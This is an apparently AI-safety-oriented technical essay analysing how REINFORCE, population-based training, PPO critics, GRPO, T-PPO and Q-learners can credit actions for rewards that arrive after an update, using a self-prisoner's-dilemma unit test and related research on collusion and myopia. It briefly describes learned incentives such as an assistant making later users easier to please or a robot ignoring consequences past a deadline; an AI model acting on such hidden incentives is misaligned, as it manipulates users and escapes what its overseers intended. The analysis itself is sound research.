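| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | A becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | no change in behaviour |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | B becomes a cooperator |

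Defection spreads to one other learner and then disappears. A defector has an advantage for only one step, because copying replaces a learner's policy but leaves the learner in its previous environment. Cooperation doesn't spread as easily. If all five learners defect and one switches to cooperating, it earns −1, the worst reward in the group, and the outer loop immediately replaces its policy. With T = 1, the outcome may therefore depend on how cooperative the population is at the start.

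Krueger and colleagues also tried REINFORCE as the outer loop, rewarding it with the sum of the last T rewards. Cooperation appeared only when T was above 1. With T = 1, the sum includes the immediate drop in reward from the latest cooperative action but not the later gain. With T = 10, it includes the drops from ten such actions and the gains from nine of them.

Carlsmith suspects that outer loops may often exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. He notes that researchers who try many algorithms and keep the ones that work are themselves an outer loop, though he thinks this pressure is weak enough to ignore. The unit test may overstate the strength of outer loops, since selection adjusts only one parameter and chooses from up to a thousand learners. Training a thousand copies of a large language model side by side would be far too expensive.

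### The dispute over per-episode reward

AI safety researchers debated whether common learning algorithms can favour behaviour whose benefits come in later episodes in the comments on a forum post by Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. One commenter, Ofer, described an algorithm that replaces all of a model's parameters with random ones whenever the model fails an episode, and changes nothing when it succeeds. The algorithm uses only the result of the current episode. Yet the models that last are those that keep succeeding, and they may do so partly by making their later episodes easier. In the unit test, if success means a reward of at least 0, a model that always defects fails by its second step, while one that always cooperates can survive indefinitely once it has started from a good state.

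Dai replied that gradient descent should behave differently, because the gradient for one episode leads away from parameters that do worse now in order to do better later. Ofer agreed. When Dai asked for a general way to tell the two kinds of algorithm apart, Paul Christiano said he knew of no mechanical test. He thought the answer was clear for Ofer's algorithm, since any policy that persists for long must do well in later episodes. He saw no obvious such mechanism in normal RL algorithms, but added that it wasn't obviously safe to assume there was none without a proof that they converge to optimising per-episode reward. When Dai asked whether such proofs existed, Christiano answered that most algorithms in use are "known to converge or roughly converge" to that result, but he didn't name a theorem.

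Christiano's answer depends on what "optimising per-episode reward" means. If each step of the unit test is an episode, a cooperator earns 0 per episode and a defector earns −1/2, so REINFORCE converges to defection, which has the lower per-episode reward. His claim holds for REINFORCE with a condition he had mentioned earlier in the thread, that the algorithm treats each episode's starting conditions as fixed. REINFORCE finds the best action given the starting state and ignores how that state came about. Q-learning is also common, and its failures in the unit test show that the claim doesn't cover every widely used method.

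Evan Hubinger raised a separate concern in the same thread. A discount factor applies between steps within an episode, and nothing in training teaches the model to stop caring at the boundary, so it may be more natural for the model to learn to care about later episodes too. Dai thought gradient descent would correct this. The unit test supports him when training includes real trade-offs between episodes, because REINFORCE then penalises giving up reward in the current episode for reward in later ones. If training includes no such trade-offs, REINFORCE has no sacrifice to penalise.

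Ofer still expected evolutionary algorithms to favour effects on later episodes, and argued this in the comments on another post, Demski (2019), *IID vs Myopia*. In his example, some models in a population make predictions that make the next round's data easier to predict. Demski pointed out that the whole population then gets the easier data, so the models that caused this gain no advantage over the others, and Ofer withdrew the argument. In the unit test, by contrast, each learner has its own copy of the environment and receives the benefits of its own cooperation. When Krueger and colleagues moved learners between environments, so that others received those benefits, cooperation fell nearly to the level of plain REINFORCE.

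### Credit without episodes

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski (2019) asks how a system could learn from experience that isn't divided into episodes. The system receives a stream of rewards with no indication of which action earned which. The decisive action may have come at step 12 and the payoff at step 32. The system also never sees what a different action would have earned. Prediction is easier, because each observation shows what the system should have predicted. Demski therefore suggests that learning to act requires a part that learns to predict, such as the critic in an actor-critic method, to guide the policy. Demski regards even dividing experience into episodes as a simple model, since it assumes that the rewards in an episode were earned by the actions in that episode.

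Demski acknowledges that policy gradients are a difficulty for this argument. A learner can credit every reward to all the actions before it, including irrelevant ones. He compares this to paying a chief executive a share of the quarter's profit without knowing whether they earned it. The errors should cancel out over time if the same situations keep recurring, but he doubts that they recur often enough in the real world.

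A policy-gradient learner can give credit across updates without a critic. Suppose REINFORCE in the unit test credits each reward to past actions with weight 1 for the latest action, 0.9 for the one before, 0.81 for the one before that, and so on, even though the parameters have changed in the meantime. With a small learning rate, the expected change in θ is roughly (½ − 0.9) p(1 − p), and the learner comes to cooperate. In the original test, REINFORCE gives no credit for later effects because its discount of zero keeps it from crediting the next reward to the earlier action.

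Learning is noisier without a critic. With a decay of 0.9, each action is credited with roughly the next ten rewards, although in the unit test it directly affects only two of them. Raising the decay to 0.99 captures effects a hundred steps away, but it also includes about a hundred rewards that may have nothing to do with the action. A critic can replace most of those rewards with a single estimate.

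## What a bootstrapped critic carries across an update in PPO

PPO uses a critic's estimate in place of most later rewards. The critic estimates the total reward expected after a state, including reward after the current rollout ends, so PPO can credit an action for reward that arrives only after the next update. Whether it does depends on what the critic observes, what experience it has learned from, and where the engineers put terminal flags.

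### PPO step by step

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes PPO as a loop. The current policy runs with fixed parameters for T steps in each of several parallel copies of the environment. The learner then computes an advantage for every recorded step, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Finally, it makes several passes of gradient ascent over the batch. All the passes use the same experience, so together they amount to one policy update. The researchers used rollouts of 2,048 steps for simulated robots and 128 steps for Atari games, where an episode can be much longer.

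PPO usually computes the advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested on simulated walking robots. It starts from the critic's TD error δₜ at each step and adds the errors of the later steps in the same rollout, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step:

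Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + … (up to the last step of the rollout)

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate relies on the critic. With λ = 0, only the one-step error remains. With λ = 1, the critic's estimates for the steps in between cancel out, which leaves

Âₜ = (discounted rewards from step t to the end of the rollout) + γ^(T−t) V(s_T) − V(sₜ)

Here s_T is the state in which the rollout stops. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same rule in practical implementations, which use the critic's value of the last state when a rollout stops before the episode ends. With λ = 1, this value is the only term that both represents reward after the rollout stops and can differ between actions. With a smaller λ, the critic's estimates at earlier steps also contribute, and each covers reward after that point too.

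The learner trains the critic by reducing the squared gap between V(sₜ) and a target. In the 2015 experiments, Schulman and colleagues used the discounted sum of observed rewards as the target. They also tried adding the GAE sum to the old estimate and noticed no difference in performance. If the rollout stops mid-episode, the target must also include V(s_T). The learner then starts the next rollout from s_T, records the reward that follows, and uses it to correct the estimate.

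The policy maximises the clipped objective, the average over the batch of

min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

The ratio ρₜ is the action's probability under the changing policy divided by its probability when the rollout began, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 when the rollout began. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability above 0.6 doesn't increase the objective any further, and if its advantage is negative, neither does lowering the probability below 0.4. On seven simulated robot tasks, the average normalised result was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Clipping limits the size of each update, but the sign of the advantage Âₜ decides its direction, so any cross-update credit must enter through Âₜ.

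### The unit test with the previous action visible

Suppose the policy and the critic can both see the previous action in the unit test, the prisoner's dilemma against one's own past self. The discount is 0.9 and the learner updates after every step. Each rollout then contains a single reward, and the gain of 1 from cooperating always arrives in the next rollout. GAE reduces to the one-step error, so λ has no effect.

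If the policy cooperates half the time, the exact values are −2 after cooperation and −3 after defection. They differ by 1 because the next reward is 1 higher after cooperation, whatever the learner then does. The advantages are:

| Previous action | Present action | Reward | 0.9 × value of next state | Minus present value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 0 | −1.8 | +2 | +0.2 |
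| Cooperated | Defects | 0.5 | −2.7 | +2 | −0.2 |
| Defected | Cooperates | −1 | −1.8 | +3 | +0.2 |
| Defected | Defects | −0.5 | −2.7 | +3 | −0.2 |

In both states, cooperating has an advantage 0.4 higher than defecting. This margin is the discounted gain of 0.9 × 1 minus the 0.5 drop in immediate reward. PPO therefore learns to cooperate, although no rollout contains both the action and its benefit.

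The break-even discount is 0.5, even if the policy behaves differently in the two states. If its probability of defecting is higher by q after defecting than after cooperating, the margin is (γ − ½)/(1 − γq), whose sign depends only on γ.

Schulman and colleagues describe the general effect with a response function, which measures how much the present action changes the expected reward at each step from the present on. With the fifty-fifty policy, cooperating changes the present reward by −0.25 relative to the average and the next reward by +0.5, and has no effect after that. Discounted, these add up to +0.2, the advantage in the table. An exact critic includes the whole response in the present step's advantage, so an update between the action and its benefit doesn't change that advantage.

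Cooperating gets this credit only after the critic has learned how the states differ in value. A new critic that values every state at zero produces a margin of −0.5, so the policy at first moves toward defecting. The estimated gap between the states has to exceed 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, before cooperating looks better. With a critic learning rate of 0.1, this takes about eight visits to each state on average. The benefit of each cooperative action goes into the critic's target for the state after cooperation, so it affects only the credit for cooperating later.

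### The same test with the previous action hidden

If the learner observes nothing, the critic assigns the same value to every step, which is −2.5 for the fifty-fifty policy. This value is the same after cooperating as after defecting, so it cancels when the two are compared, leaving a margin of −0.5. Raising the discount to 0.999 or adding training data doesn't help, but a memory of earlier steps would, because it would make the previous action visible again.

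Longer rollouts change the result. If the next step belongs to the same rollout, its reward enters the sum with weight γλ. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95 this weight is 0.855, so the margin is +0.355 at every step except the last, where it is still −0.5. The average depends on the length of the rollout:

| Steps per rollout | Average margin for cooperating |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.07 |
| 3 | +0.07 |
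| 128 | +0.35 |

With three or more steps per rollout, the policy learns to cooperate. It uses the same probability of cooperating at every step, so it also cooperates at the last step before each update, even though PPO penalizes cooperation there. Cooperation just before an update therefore doesn't prove that credit crosses the update. A better test would show the policy its position in the rollout. It should then learn to defect at the last step if the previous action is hidden, but keep cooperating if the previous action is visible.

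Most real critics will be partly right. Let Δ be the critic's estimated gap between the two states, which should be 1. For a policy that acts the same way in both states, the margin is −½ + γΔ at the last step and −½ + γ[λ + (1 − λ)Δ] at the others. With Δ = 0.5 and the settings above, the margin is −0.05 at the last step and +0.38 elsewhere. Within the rollout, the observed reward makes up for most of the critic's error, but there is no observed reward at the cut.

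The difference grows with the delay. The usual robot settings are γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. If an action changes a reward 100 steps later, and every observed state in between shows that the change is coming, an exact critic gives that reward a weight of γ¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. If no observation shows it, the weight is (γλ)¹⁰⁰, or 0.002, and only if the reward falls within the same rollout.

At an update, the critic can thus estimate later rewards only from what the observed state shows and what it has learned from earlier experience. Suppose a support assistant is trained with a critic, and an update comes in the middle of a conversation. If the user has just written an angry message, the critic can assign the state a low value because similar messages led to low scores before. The update then lowers the probability of the answer that provoked the message, before the final score is known. If the user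 is just as annoyed but writes politely, the value stays high and the answer is not penalized.

Advantage estimates near the point where a rollout is cut off rely most on the critic, and some researchers leave them out of the update. *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2023) found that incomplete trajectories cause a large bias in GAE, and proposed using only part of the estimates for the update. In the hidden version of the unit test, dropping the last step of each rollout would leave only steps with a margin of +0.355, so the agent would learn to cooperate even from two-step rollouts.

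### Effects through the update itself

The estimate from PPO's critic doesn't separately include benefits that come from a change in the policy's parameters, such as the extra 0.19 in the earlier REINFORCE example. The critic's input is the observed state, so two actions that lead to the same observed state get the same estimate of future reward, even if one leads to a much better update.

The observed state can still contain information about the update. When the policy in the visible unit test defects 90% of the time, a cooperative action moves the parameter θ toward cooperation by 0.324 times the learning rate, while a defection moves it in the same direction by only 0.004 times the learning rate. The policy has therefore just changed noticeably in the state that follows cooperation. If this change affects later rewards, it also affects the value the critic learns for that state, but that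 value combines the effect with the direct gain of 1. Separating the two would require something like a critic that takes the policy's parameters as an input.

### A critic fitted to earlier policies

The critic always lags behind the policy. In the 2015 algorithm, the learner computes the advantages with a critic fitted to earlier batches, updates the policy, and then fits the critic to the new batch. Schulman and colleagues chose this order because fitting the critic first would add bias. In the extreme case, the critic would match the new batch perfectly, every TD error would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

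As a result, credit for reward after an update reflects how earlier policies fared in similar states. In the visible unit test, this affects only the size of the credit. With a discount of 0.9, the true gap in value between the states ranges from 0.79 to 5, depending on how the policy reacts to its previous action. Even the smallest gap is 0.71 after discounting, which is more than the 0.5 reward lost by cooperating. The estimates of a critic that is accurate for any earlier policy therefore still favour cooperation.

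In other tasks, the lag can reverse the sign of the credit. Suppose the support assistant can close a difficult ticket now for a score of 0.5 or leave notes and continue the next day. Earlier versions scored 0.3 on average when they resumed such tickets, but the current version would score 0.8. PPO discourages leaving notes until the critic has trained on enough of the better results. This takes longer when the assistant leaves notes less often.

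*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) studies this dependence in general. The guaranteed improvement from an update is proportional to the estimated gain minus the critic's average error on the states the new policy will visit. But the critic learns from states the old policy visited. In Four Rooms, a small grid world, PPO's critic overestimated the value of rarely visited areas, and the policy got worse there. Later updates taught the policy to avoid these areas, so the critic rarely received the data that would have corrected it. Random slips still took the agent there, and performance collapsed around the 80th round of training.

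Sandhu and Parr's remedy is to hold the policy under evaluation fixed for several rounds while a separate, changing policy collects the data. In Four Rooms, the method first changed the policy under evaluation at round 30, and it converged to the optimal policy. On 16 Atari games, a version that changed that policy only after the critic's estimates settled outperformed PPO on 11, six of them by a statistically significant margin.

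PPO gives an action no extra advantage for leading to an informative state that improves the critic's later estimates. The policy's influence on the critic's data still affects the unit test, however. If the policy reaches 99% defection before the critic has learned the gap, only one step in a hundred leads to the state after cooperation, so credit for cooperating develops very slowly.

### Terminal flags and time limits

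If the engineer puts a terminal flag on every step of the visible unit test, the margin falls from +0.4 to −0.5, although the environment hasn't changed. The average margin is −0.05 with a flag on every second step and +0.10 with a flag on every third step. A learner that can't see when the flags are coming will defect if they come every second step and cooperate if they come every third.

Many programs set such flags for reasons unrelated to the task. Robot simulators, for example, often stop after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can practise from varied starting positions. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) argue that if the agent has only a fixed time to act, it should observe how much is left, and the value after the deadline should be zero. If the time limit is only a training device, they argue, the learner should keep the critic's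 estimate when time runs out and use zero only when the task ends, for instance because the robot has fallen. They call this second approach partial-episode bootstrapping.

In the simplest experiment in "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning", an agent moves around a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, and an episode lasts at most three steps. A Q-learning agent that treats the time limit as a real ending learns to head for the nearer reward. With partial-episode bootstrapping, it learns to head for the 50 from anywhere, even from cells more than three steps away. No single episode covers a path that long, so the agent has to learn it from the values of the states where earlier episodes stopped.

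The researchers then changed PPO's advantage estimates in the same way. They trained simulated hopping and walking robots in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million steps. The agents that bootstrapped from the critic's estimate at the time limit clearly outperformed standard PPO. In another task, an agent pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the one without.

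When the agents could see the remaining time and rewards stopped at the deadline, the hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The fall doesn't reduce the robot's reward because its consequences come after the deadline. A system that can observe when the consequences of its actions stop affecting its reward can learn to neglect any that come later.

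These simulators reset at the time limit, so the rewards that the critic predicts beyond it never occur. The learner gets credit for what would have happened if the episode had continued. In an environment that persists, such as a conversation that goes on after the update, the same code gives credit for consequences that do happen. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) lists this "infinite bootstrap" trick among the design choices that make results in simulated locomotion hard to predict. Engineers may therefore switch it on to make a robot walk better, without considering how it affects incentives across updates.

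### How developers train language models

In language-model training, each token is an action and the state is the text so far. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes the common settings, in which the discount is 1.0, the reward comes only with the token that ends the response, and the episode stops there. The critic may value every token by the response's likely final score, but the value after the last token is zero, so no credit crosses an update made between complete responses.

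Many developers have dropped the critic. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that PPO's critic is usually about as large as the language model itself, so it requires substantial extra memory and computation. GRPO avoids this by not using a critic. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping and changes only the advantage, which is the same for every token in a response. Since GRPO has no estimate of what follows a response, it can credit a token only for reward that the developers have attached to that response.

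Some researchers have since returned to using critics, mostly for long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance found that standard PPO failed on such tasks for two reasons. First, developers often initialise the critic from a reward model that gives low scores to incomplete responses. The critic's estimate then rises as the response goes on, which inflates the advantages of early tokens, and the model learns to write shorter responses. Second, with λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.006 for a token 100 positions earlier.

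The VC-PPO method first trains the critic on responses from a fixed policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that the critic learns from actual outcomes, but keeps λ = 0.95 for the policy. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it scored 48.8%, versus 38.9% for GRPO. A follow-up system from the same company, *VAPO* (2025), raises λ for longer responses and scored 60.4 on the 2024 problems, about ten points above the best earlier method without a critic.

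*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such comparisons usually test only one batch size. In the paper's more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, PPO generally did better with small batches and GRPO caught up with large ones. On single-turn mathematics problems, GRPO matched a lightly bootstrapped PPO at 256 responses per batch. On computer tasks of up to 64 turns, it needed about 2,000, though with only one training run per setting. Running long tasks takes a lot of compute, which favours small batches, so developers of long-running agents have a practical reason to bring critics back.

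A critic alone doesn't reward a system for effects that come after its next update. Wei and colleagues also set the value after the final step to zero, so in their agent tasks the credit covers all the turns of one task but nothing after it.

### Updates in the middle of a response

In another ByteDance system, the critic carries credit past an update. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this system, T-PPO, which is designed to reduce the time processors sit idle while the longest responses in a batch finish. T-PPO generates responses in windows of at most 8,000 tokens. After each window, it updates the policy, and the updated policy continues any unfinished responses. A response can be up to 24,000 tokens long, so it can span three windows and two rounds of updates.

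Tokens in the first window get their advantages before anyone knows whether the final answer is right. With no reward yet and a discount of 1, each TD error is the change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next. A token that raises the critic's estimate that the answer will be correct gains probability, even though later versions of the model will write that answer. The system trains the critic only on finished responses and their actual results, and some of those responses were written by several successive versions of the model. The critic's input includes all the text so far, so this is a large-scale counterpart of the unit test with the previous action visible.

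At the cut, T-PPO assumes the next state has the same value as the last one, so the last token has a TD error of zero. Engineers can also leave out the most recent tokens, whose estimates may be especially noisy. T-PPO scored 62 on the 2024 AIME problems and took 60% less time than ordinary PPO to reach comparable performance. These results show that the method works overall, but they don't measure how much of the learning came from credit across updates.

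The credit may be weaker in practice than the formula suggests. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO critics for language models distinguish between responses but fail to track changes in value within a response, which it calls value flattening. If the critic gave exactly the same value to every token of an unfinished response, the TD errors would be zero and the tokens before the cut would get no credit.

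### Agents whose memory outlasts a task

T-PPO's credit stops at the end of the response by design. When an agent keeps a memory file or returns to the same users, the consequences of one task continue into the next. The table shows how far credit reaches under different settings.

| Training setup | What follows the last recorded step | Furthest reward that can earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on complete responses | Nothing | The score of the response |
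| VC-PPO or VAPO on complete responses | A value of zero | The score of the response |
| T-PPO on partial responses | The critic's estimate | The score of the response, after one or more updates |
| Multi-turn agent with a terminal flag after each task | A value of zero | The end of the task |
| Agent with lasting memory and no flag between tasks | The critic's estimate for the opening of the next task | Later tasks, as far as the discount allows |

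The setup in the last row would give an agent credit for leaving itself useful notes. The critic's input at the start of the next task would include the memory file, so the critic could learn to predict higher scores when the notes are good. The agent could get credit in the same way for making later users easier to please, if their messages or the file showed that they were.

Deleting the flag alone from a current training program would probably not produce this result. With a discount of 1, the value of a state would be the sum of rewards over all future tasks, which has no limit. If each task earned 0.6 on average, the estimates would keep growing, and engineers would probably notice. They would need a discount below 1, but a per-token discount can shrink later rewards too quickly. With γ = 0.99, a reward 10,000 tokens away has practically no weight, and giving it half weight requires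 γ = 0.99993. Discounting once per task would be simpler. At 0.9 per task, a note that lowers the current task's score by 0.5 and raises the next task's by 1 has the same +0.4 margin as cooperation in the unit test.

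## How a myopic value learner can come to favour its later self

PPO's critic credits an action for later reward by valuing the state it leads to. A Q-learner with a discount factor of zero and no observations can't do this. In the unit test, it stores only two numbers, one for the reward that follows cooperating and one for the reward that follows defecting. Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, so the learner should defect, but Krueger and colleagues found that it sometimes cooperates for tens of thousands of steps.

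### The experiment

The learner keeps each action's value as a sample average, the plain average of all the rewards that have followed that action so far. At each step it takes the action with the higher average, except that 10% of the time it picks at random. Half of the random picks land on the favoured action, so the learner takes the other action on about 5% of steps. The experiment uses no population-based training or other outer loop.

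In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated on most steps, typically 80–90%, and both averages stayed near −0.07. In the other runs it learned to defect, with values of about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. These runs lasted 3,000 steps. The cooperation also persisted when Krueger and colleagues ran the experiment for 50,000 steps, though they note that they haven't proved it permanent.

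The result depends on the learner's starting conditions. The researchers gave it one synthetic memory of defecting after a defection, with its reward of −0.5, and set the first hidden state to "cooperated" instead of flipping a coin. Without a start of this kind, the learner always ended up defecting.

The start matters because the early averages contain very few rewards. A first cooperative step earns 0 if the hidden state is "cooperated", which is better than the remembered −0.5, but −1 if it is "defected", which is worse. Even after a good start, a few cooperative steps that follow defections can pull the average for cooperating below the average for defecting. If the learner has cooperated three times for a reward of 0 each time, two cooperative steps that each follow a defection lower the average to −0.4, and a third lowers it to −0.5. A learner that defects on 95% of steps earns about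 −0.45 on average when it defects, so defecting keeps the higher average. Its rare cooperative steps then earn about −0.95 on average, which lowers the average for cooperating further.

### The cycle behind the cooperative runs

In the cooperative runs, the favoured action keeps changing. Suppose that after 1,000 steps the learner has cooperated 860 times and defected 140 times, and both averages are −0.07, with cooperating ahead by a hair. A random defection then sets off the following sequence:

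| Step | Action | Previous action | Reward | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects (at random) | Cooperated | 0.5 | −0.0700 | −0.0660 |
| 2 | Defects | Defected | −0.5 | −0.0700 | −0.0690 |
| 3 | Defects | Defected | −0.5 | −0.0700 | −0.0720 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defected | −1 | −0.0711 | −0.0720 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperated | 0 | −0.0710 | −0.0720 |

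The random defection gets a high reward because it follows cooperation, and this raises the learned value of defecting above that of cooperating. The learner then chooses to defect, but each of these defections gets a low reward because it follows another defection. After two of them, cooperating has the higher learned value again, and the learner cooperates until the next random defection, about 20 steps later on average.

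At every step in the table, defecting would have earned 0.5 more than cooperating. The averages don't show this because of the Simpson's paradox described earlier, except that here the two groups are the learner's own cooperative and defecting stretches rather than two separate policies. Krueger and colleagues likewise attribute the result to the correlation between successive actions.

### How much correlation it takes

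One can work out exactly how closely successive actions must match. Let c be the share of steps on which the learner cooperates, and u the share on which it cooperates after defecting. Over a long run the learner switches equally often in each direction, so u is also the share of steps on which it defects after cooperating. The two averages are then

cooperating: −u/c

defecting: −½ + u/(1 − c)

and cooperating is ahead by

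½ − u/[c(1 − c)]

If the learner drew each action independently from a fixed policy, u would equal c(1 − c), and the average for cooperating would be ½ lower however cooperative the policy was. The averages are equal when the learner switches half as often as it would with independent draws. This is the same threshold as for the earlier learner that repeats its last action with probability ρ, which comes to cooperate if ρ exceeds ½. Here the learner repeats itself because the updates favour one action for a while and then the other, not because of anything in the policy.

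The formula also accounts for the reported values. If both averages are −0.07, the average reward per step must be −0.07. In the unit test, the average reward is −0.5 times the share of steps on which the learner defects. The learner therefore defects on 14% of steps and cooperates on 86%, which is within the range that Krueger and colleagues observed.

The calculation uses no discount factor and no prediction of the next state. Cooperation gets credit for its later benefit only because the learner tends to repeat its actions. When Krueger and colleagues moved these learners between copies of the environment, as they had done with the populations, none of the learners cooperated more than half the time.

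### Spontaneous coupling between two learners

Economists have studied a similar cycle in markets, where pricing programs may keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses two Q-learners that play each other and have no memory of past rounds. Each player starts a round with two dollars and can keep them or put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, each player gets 3.6 if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets 1.8 and the other gets 3.8. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does.

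In simulations with 10% exploration, the learners mostly kept their money when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated much of the time, with irregular interruptions. While both cooperate, an occasional random defection pays 3.8, and the estimated value of defecting slowly rises. When one learner switches to defecting, cooperating pays the other only 1.8, so it soon switches too. Mutual defection pays 2, and the estimated value of defecting drops quickly. Meanwhile the learners rarely cooperate, so the estimated value of cooperating stays close to what it was during mutual cooperation. Both learners return to cooperating at about the same time, before either has learned much about cooperating against a defector. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two sets of estimates spontaneous coupling.

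To find out when it occurs, they replaced the random, step-by-step learning process with a smooth one in which each update is very small, and assumed that both learners start with the same values. Coupling is then possible only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The limit is 67% for g = 1.8 and 18% for g = 1.2. Below the limit, the starting values determine whether the learners end up in the cycle or in lasting defection. With g = 1.8 and 10% exploration, the theory predicts that learners in the cycle favour cooperation about 99% of the time.

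The unit test fits into this family. In the pool game, a player who cooperates gives up 2 − g, and the other player gains g. In the unit test, the learner gives up ½ and its later self gains 1. The ratio of loss to gain is the same in both when g = 4/3. The limit on exploration is then 29%, well above the 10% that Krueger and colleagues used.

The limit doesn't depend on the discount factor. These learners use one (0.9 in the simulations), but they don't distinguish between states, so the discounted term cancels when the two actions are compared. The same term cancels for a PPO critic that can't see the previous action.

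Banchio and Mantegazza also found coupling with a discount of zero, in a pricing game. Two firms each charge either 0.5 or 2, and customers buy from the cheaper one. Each firm earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. If one undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. A firm earns more by charging the low price whatever its rival charges, but from some starting values the learners settle on the high price.

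Feedback on unchosen actions removes the coupling. If each firm can work out what the price it didn't choose would have earned in the same round, it can update both values. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners with this feedback learn the dominant action, as long as the other players keep trying every action now and then. The underlying condition is that the learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate. In the unit test, both averages would then include the same hidden states, and defecting would be ahead by exactly 0.5. However, this only works if the learner knows how the environment would have responded to the action it didn't take. In the pricing game, a firm can work this out from the rival's price and the demand curve, but a support assistant can't observe how a user would have rated an answer it didn't give.

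### Designers who choose their own exploration rates

High exploration prevents coupling, so coupling might not survive when competing firms each choose the settings that suit them best. Conjeaud (2023), in *Spontaneous coupling of Q-learning algorithms in equilibrium*, studied this as a game in which two designers each pick an exploration rate for a learner in the pool game and receive that learner's long-run payoff.

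While both learners favour cooperation, a designer gains somewhat from more exploration, because the extra random defections exploit the other player. Too much exploration breaks the cycle, and both then earn less. For example, if one learner always acts at random, the other faces a fixed opponent and learns to defect. Conjeaud proves that coupling remains possible in every Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning every pair of exploration rates from which neither designer gains by deviating alone. In one such equilibrium, neither learner explores at all.

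In his simulations, he detected no coupling when g was below 1.4, although Banchio and Mantegazza's formula allows it there at low exploration rates. He suggests that his detection method may have missed some cases, but concludes that learners rarely reach the cycle when g is that low. The unit test corresponds to a g of about 1.33, just below the range where he detected coupling. This fits with Krueger and colleagues' experiment, which needed a special start.

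### Learners that remember the last round

Q-learners that can see the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma sometimes cooperate because they have learned that defecting lowers their later reward. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent playing against a copy of itself moves from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift if its starting values are optimistic enough. An agent using this strategy cooperates whenever both players did the same thing in the previous round. If one player defects, both defect in the next round, so the gain from defecting is followed by a loss.

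This strategy is stable only if the learner gives the later loss enough weight. In the pool game with g = 1.8, the discount factor must be above 0.125, because defecting gains 0.2 now and loses 1.6 in the next round. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore stops learners from cooperating in this way, but it doesn't rule out spontaneous coupling.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied learners that have the same one-round memory, never stop exploring and use a constant learning rate. These learners don't settle on one strategy, so the researchers measured the share of time they spend on each. For some settings, the learners spent most of their time on cooperative strategies. This measure also suits the unit test, where the final policy would be misleading because the learner keeps switching between cooperating and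 defecting.

### The unit test as Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, a person can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box that contains a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the person to leave the open one. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes yields a little more than taking it alone, but people who take only the closed box tend to end up with more money.

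*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies what value learners do when the reward depends on the policy as well as on the action. In one example, a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days of a trial, and careful driving may get better results. If all cars of that type drive carefully and other drivers know it, those drivers may cut in more often, which makes careful driving less attractive.

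In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor expects one-boxing with the same probability that the policy gives to it. The payoffs are:

| | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected both | 5 | 0 |
| Predictor expected one | 15 | 10 |

These are the rewards of the unit test multiplied by ten, plus ten, where cooperating corresponds to one-boxing. The unit test uses the previous action in place of the prediction. As long as the policy stays the same, the previous action is a random draw from it, just like the prediction.

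Bell and colleagues prove that if a value learner converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, meaning that each action the policy takes is the best available given that the learner follows that policy. The theorem requires that exploration fades away and that the learned values become accurate if the policy settles. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 per round instead of 10. A learner in the unit test that converges under these conditions must therefore converge to defecting.

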